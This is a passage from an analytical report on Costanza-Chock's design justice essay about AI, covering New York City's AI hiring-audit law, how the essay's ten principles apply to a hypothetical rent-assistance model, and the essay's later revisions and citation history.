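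In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. It accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

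DCWP has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Law firms have an interest in predicting stricter enforcement, so this advice is weak evidence that enforcement has become stricter.

### The ten principles in one project

Costanza-Chock's essay closes with ten principles that cover much more than audits. Two concern the purpose of design, which should heal and empower communities without exploiting people or the earth. Four concern control. Designers should center the people directly affected, act as facilitators, treat everyone as an expert on their own experience, and work toward results that the community leads and controls. The remaining four concern method. Designers should put a design's impact before their intentions,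 let change emerge from an accountable process, share their knowledge and tools, and look for what already works before making something new.

A hypothetical project shows where the principles would make a difference. A city wants a machine-learning model to decide who gets emergency rent money first, by predicting which applicants will otherwise lose their homes.

Developers who center those affected would bring tenants in before choosing what the model should predict. Engineers would probably train it on court eviction records, because those are easy to get. Tenants could tell them that many people leave after a threat, or come home to changed locks, and never appear in court. The principle does not settle which tenants to ask, or whether small landlords who depend on the rent also count as affected.

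If the city judged the model by its impact, it would measure success by tracking who kept their homes after the model went into use. It would have to change or drop a model that left people worse off, even if the model was accurate. Officials would still need to choose how long to track the results and what to compare them with, and decide how much harm to one group they would accept for a benefit to another.

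Developers who look first for what already works might drop the project. A tenants' union may already run a hotline that finds people in trouble early, and the city could pay for more staff there. But if the hotline handles 300 cases a year and the city has 30,000, the principle doesn't settle whether to expand the hotline, copy it or build the model after all.

### Who speaks, and who decides

A community has no obvious spokesperson. In the 2020 book *Design Justice*, Costanza-Chock favors working with community organizations over recruiting unaffiliated individuals. This helps because an organization's members can remove a leader who misrepresents them, which isn't possible with a workshop volunteer. But an organization can still overlook some of the people it claims to represent. Crenshaw's article argues that feminist politics centered on white women and antiracist politics on Black men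 or the Black middle class, so both movements could overlook Black women. A tenants' union might similarly represent leaseholders but overlook the people who rent rooms from them.

The principles also include no rule for resolving disagreements among the people affected. Tenants about to lose their homes and families already in shelters may both want the rent money, and both have direct experience of the harm. The principles on facilitation and accountable process suggest that these groups should negotiate. That is a sensible way to begin, but the project still needs to settle beforehand who votes, who can veto and what happens if talks fail. Otherwise, whoever controls the budget will again make the decision.

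A worse outcome is consultation that doesn't change who holds power. New York's audit law went through two rounds of public hearings and comments from employers, vendors and advocacy groups. According to research that Gerchick and colleagues summarize, industry lobbying still helped shape which tools the law covers and which protected groups it omits. The principles go well beyond consultation by calling for results that communities control, but few companies have a reason to agree to that voluntarily.

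Costanza-Chock's later work relies less on goodwill. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people connected with AI auditing and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They recommended that the law require independent audits and disclosure of the main findings, that people likely to be harmed take part directly in the audits, and that there be a standard way to report harm. The recommendations combine the essay's two demands, because the people at risk could help choose what an auditor tests. Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor and a published summary, but it gives job applicants no part in the audit.

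The essay's demands are hardest to meet for general-purpose models. A city can find and invite the few thousand applicants to a rent program, but a chatbot with a billion users has no comparable community, and its developer cannot know in advance everything people will use it for. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024), Suresh and colleagues propose putting participation in a layer between the general model and its applications, where people in a field such as health care or journalism would set shared rules and build shared data. These groups would be small enough to organize, but the company that trained the underlying model would still control it.

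Developers can also survey people's preferences on a large scale, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues did with 15,000 people in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). People's preferences varied much more than the answers of the 21 language models in the study. A model's usual answers are so alike that asking people to choose between them reveals little about what they want. Offering a wider range of answers gives developers better information, but participants still cannot refuse the product or decide what it is for, which the network's principles would let them do.

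## How the essay has circulated and how often it is cited

Costanza-Chock reused the essay in a 2019 talk, in the introduction to a 2020 book and as a chapter of a 2021 collection. Across these versions, they corrected several mistakes, dropped most of the reply to Ito and put more emphasis on refusing to build some systems. The reuse makes it hard to count how often other people cite the essay.

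### The July 2018 revisions

The *Journal of Design and Science* lets authors edit their work after publication. The last listed update to Costanza-Chock's essay was on 27 July 2018, eleven days after it appeared. MIT's comparative media studies department seems to have copied the text before some of the edits, and for that reason it tells readers to cite the journal.

Most of the differences are small. In the department's copy, Costanza-Chock misspells the names of Joy Buolamwini and the security expert Bruce Schneier, and leaves the placeholder "[Winner]" where a reference to the political theorist Langdon Winner belongs. In the 27 July text, Costanza-Chock spells both names correctly and links to Winner's article.

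One edit changes the source named in the text for the finding that computer vision does worst on images of Black women. The department's copy credits the finding to "the Coded Gaze", Buolamwini's general name for bias in such systems. The later text credits it to "Gender Shades", the study that measured the error rates, and gives the full reference in a note. The department's copy has a note number at the same place but leaves out the notes themselves, so the reference may have been there from the start.

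Other mistakes survived. On 27 July the essay still called Hughes Helicopters "Hugh Helicopters", and it still misdescribed two of Crenshaw's three court cases.

### The 2019 talk

On 13 May 2019 Costanza-Chock spoke at an event called "Co-Opting AI: Justice". Public Books published the transcript as *Designing AI with Justice*. Like the essay, it begins with the scanner and ends with the ten principles, but Costanza-Chock draws a different lesson from the scanner. In the essay, Costanza-Chock called for intersectional audits and more inclusive data sets. In the talk, Costanza-Chock does not mention audits and says that no data set can fix cisnormativity, because colonizers violently imposed it on the Americas over hundreds of years.

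This fits the airport case fairly well. Collecting more scans of trans travelers and sorting them into the same two categories would have kept the buttons and the staffing rule. But Costanza-Chock overstates the point. TSA later removed the buttons and reported far fewer false alarms, so an engineering change can help a good deal even when the norm behind the old design is centuries old.

Costanza-Chock also spends much of the talk on people who refuse a technology outright. More than 180 residents of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn were fighting their landlord's plan for a face-recognition lock, several cities had banned police use of facial recognition, and Google's workers had pushed the company to give up Project Maven, a military contract for drone AI. But Costanza-Chock says, "I am not ready to give up on machine learning," and describes how a team might build an AI x-ray system with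 the people it will affect at the center and the engineers in support.

### The book's introduction

Costanza-Chock's 2020 book *Design Justice* (MIT Press) opens with a much longer version of the essay, titled *#TravelingWhileTrans, Design Justice, and Escape from the Matrix of Domination*. Costanza-Chock mentions writing part of that version in 2018, so the reworking began within months of the essay, possibly alongside it.

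| | Essay, 2018 | Talk, 2019 | Book introduction, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner story | Told in full | Told briefly | Told in full |
| Ito's manifesto | Answered throughout | Absent | Mentioned once, with Ito's name in a note |
| The Singularity | Called less likely than everyday erasure | Absent | Absent |
| Intersectional audits | Demanded | Absent | Demanded |
| Refusing to build a system | Not proposed | Praised | Proposed for "many cases" |
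| The ten principles | Near the end | At the end | Near the beginning |

The introduction keeps the essay's sentence about AI erasing people on the margins but drops its reference to the Singularity. The essay gave no support for comparing the two dangers, so the cut doesn't weaken the argument, but anyone who wants to cite Costanza-Chock's view of them has to go back to the essay. The introduction also omits the warning against blaming the ecological crisis on capitalism alone and the closing appeal to heed the Zapatistas, the Indigenous rebels of southern Mexico, though it keeps one of their slogans.

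Some of the changes are corrections. In the introduction, the screen highlights only Costanza-Chock's groin, which suggests that the essay's "chest and groin" was a slip. Costanza-Chock changes "facial recognition systems" to "facial analysis systems" in the claim about bias, since Buolamwini and Gebru tested the latter, and now names Gebru as well as Buolamwini. Costanza-Chock no longer says that the women in the pharmaceutical case won damages "as women".

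The introduction repeats the essay's mistake about what the court found on race in the General Motors case and makes it worse by adding a reason for the supposed finding, that the company employed many Black men on the line. It also keeps the claim about clickworkers, attaching two more scholars' names but adding nothing about the scanner. Costanza-Chock keeps the figure of about 100,000 immigrants under watch but now gives a source for that passage, a 2018 article by the journalists Drew Harwell and Nick Miroff.

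The introduction gives more detail about the other travelers whom scanners burden. The essay only listed groups, such as Muslims and people with disabilities. In the introduction, Costanza-Chock explains that officers often search Black women's hair, that headwraps put Sikh men and Muslim women at risk, and that a prosthesis or an implanted medical device can set off the machine. The sources include ProPublica's reporting and *Dark Matters*, a book by the sociologist Simone Browne. This is better support than the essay had, but most of it still concerns one group at a time.

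Costanza-Chock also credits others more carefully in the book than in the essay. The essay used the hashtag #TravelingWhileTrans as a heading without saying where it came from. A note in the book's introduction describes how Shadi Petosky drew national attention to the treatment of trans travelers by live-tweeting her own search at the Orlando airport. Costanza-Chock also says that they did not invent the term "design justice" and explains how the principles came about. Una Lee, Jenny Lee and Melissa Moore planned the 2015 workshop where about thirty people drafted them. The network's coordinators refined the draft over the next year, and the network revised it again in 2017 and released the current wording in 2018. More than 300 people and organizations had adopted the principles by the time the book came out.

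An anonymous reviewer of the book manuscript saw a tension between Costanza-Chock's setting out a framework as a single author and their claim to amplify what a movement knows. Costanza-Chock accepts the point and promises to remind readers of it. They also describe the book's evidence, which includes more than 100 interviews and eleven focus groups with technologists and others across the United States. The essay included no comparable evidence. Its claims about how designers work may draw partly on the same research, but readers could not have known that from the essay alone.

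Two additions in the introduction relate directly to weak points in the essay. One is a passage from Collins, who writes that "no one group has a clear angle of vision" and applies this to subordinate groups as well as dominant ones. The introduction states this consequence explicitly, which the essay had left undeveloped, but still gives no method for settling disagreements between harmed groups.

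The other addition is Costanza-Chock's claim that in many cases the right response is to refuse to design a system at all. Costanza-Chock makes it after repeating the demand for intersectional audits, and points ahead to a discussion of #TechWontBuildIt, a movement of technology workers who turn down harmful projects. The claim answers much of the objection that a harmful system can pass an audit by being equally accurate for everyone, though designers still have to work out which cases call for refusal.

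### The 2021 chapter

The 2021 chapter is closer to the original essay than the 2020 book is. Its opening paragraph has light copyedits, such as "June 2017" for "June of 2017", and keeps the description of the Allied Media Conference as a "temporary autonomous zone", which Costanza-Chock had cut from the book. The chapter also keeps the essay's title, apart from the periods in "A.I.", and the heading of its first part. The latest version in print is therefore based on the 2018 text rather than the fuller 2020 one.

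Booksellers first listed the collection as *Resisting Reduction*, edited by Ito, with publication dates of September 2019 and then February 2020. The announced contents were Ito's manifesto and nine responses. The collection was published on 5 October 2021 as *Against Reduction*, with seven essays and an introduction by Kate Darling. Its title page lists Arista and colleagues as authors and names no editor. The publisher's description still credits Ito's manifesto as the inspiration, but neither the description nor the booksellers' listings explain the changes.

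The 2018 essay has a Creative Commons license that lets anyone copy, translate or adapt it, even for profit, as long as they give credit and note any changes. The chapter in *Against Reduction* has a stricter license that prohibits commercial use and the sharing of adapted versions, so the essay is a better starting point for a translator.

### Who passed it on

On 17 July 2018, the day after publication, someone bookmarked the essay in a feed at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. The center also posted a notice that month, quoting the essay's closing call to listen to the most marginalized people. Costanza-Chock was a faculty associate there, so the center was partly promoting the work of one of its own members. Berkman Klein Center (2019) later promoted the talk too, quoting the line that design justice "goes beyond fairness".

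GenderIT (2018), a feminist site about internet policy, had less of a stake in the essay and was more enthusiastic. In its notice, the site calls the essay "an essential read" and says design justice may be an "incomparable tool" against discrimination toward transgender, intersex and gender-diverse people. It also mentions Crenshaw's and Collins's ideas and the network's principles, and asks whether they could help people build fairer systems.

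By 2020, the scanner story was reaching readers through the book. MIT News' *Design, power, and justice* opens with it before turning to hackathons and the origins of Twitter. In HASTAC's *Collaborative Book Review* (2022), the interviewer praised the principles for countering "one size fits all" design.

All this attention was friendly. The 2018 notices and the MIT News article leave out intersectional audits, although these are Costanza-Chock's most specific demand. The essay's story and values evidently spread more easily. But such publicity is not evidence of how scholars use the essay or how many disagree with it. Ovalle and colleagues, for instance, cite Costanza-Chock as an ally while criticizing an approach that the essay partly uses.

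There is also little evidence that the essay has been taught. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti included it in an online reading list under the heading "Week 2 (September 12 & 14): What is technology and why regulate it?" The list looks very much like a course schedule, but it doesn't include the name of a course or university. A computing-ethics site at Notre Dame hosts a copy of the essay, and a Duke University site hosts the book's introduction, but neither copy has a course name on it.

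### Why the citations are hard to count

Neither the essay nor the 2020 book has a confirmed citation count from Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex or Crossref as of early December 2026. MIT's repository record for the essay does not show one either.

Any citation count for the essay would depend heavily on how an index handles the different versions. Authors can cite the airport scanner story from the essay, the book or the 2021 chapter, and an index that keeps separate records will divide those citations among them. An index that merges the essay with the chapter will show a higher count for the same scholarship. The book's total would not be directly comparable with the essay's, because authors may be citing any of its five chapters for reasons unrelated to airports or AI.

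Catalog errors add to the confusion. One library credits the chapter to all ten people in the collection, in alphabetical order, so a scholar who imports its record would cite Arista, Costanza-Chock and colleagues (2021), *Design Justice, AI, and Escape from the Matrix of Domination*. A Malaysian university's catalog dates Costanza-Chock's essay to 2019 and their 2018 conference paper to 2021, probably the years when MIT added them to its repository. Citations with the correct date can also be ambiguous, since "Costanza-Chock 2018" could mean the essay or the conference paper, and both titles begin with "Design Justice".

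The indexes also cover different parts of the literature. Crossref, the organization that registers permanent identifiers for scholarly works, reported more than 2 billion citation links (Crossref, 2026), but it relies on publishers to submit their reference lists, so a citation can be missing if the citing publisher never did. In its *Cited-by* guidance, Crossref warns publishers that leaving out their own references will probably lower their citation counts by at least 20%. Rankless, which uses data from the free scholarship database OpenAlex, cautions on its page for another journal, *Design Science*, that records can be incomplete and that coverage differs between journals. Such gaps are more likely to affect an essay in a small web journal than an article in an established one, and many of the activists and designers this essay was written for do not publish in places that any of these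 indexes cover.
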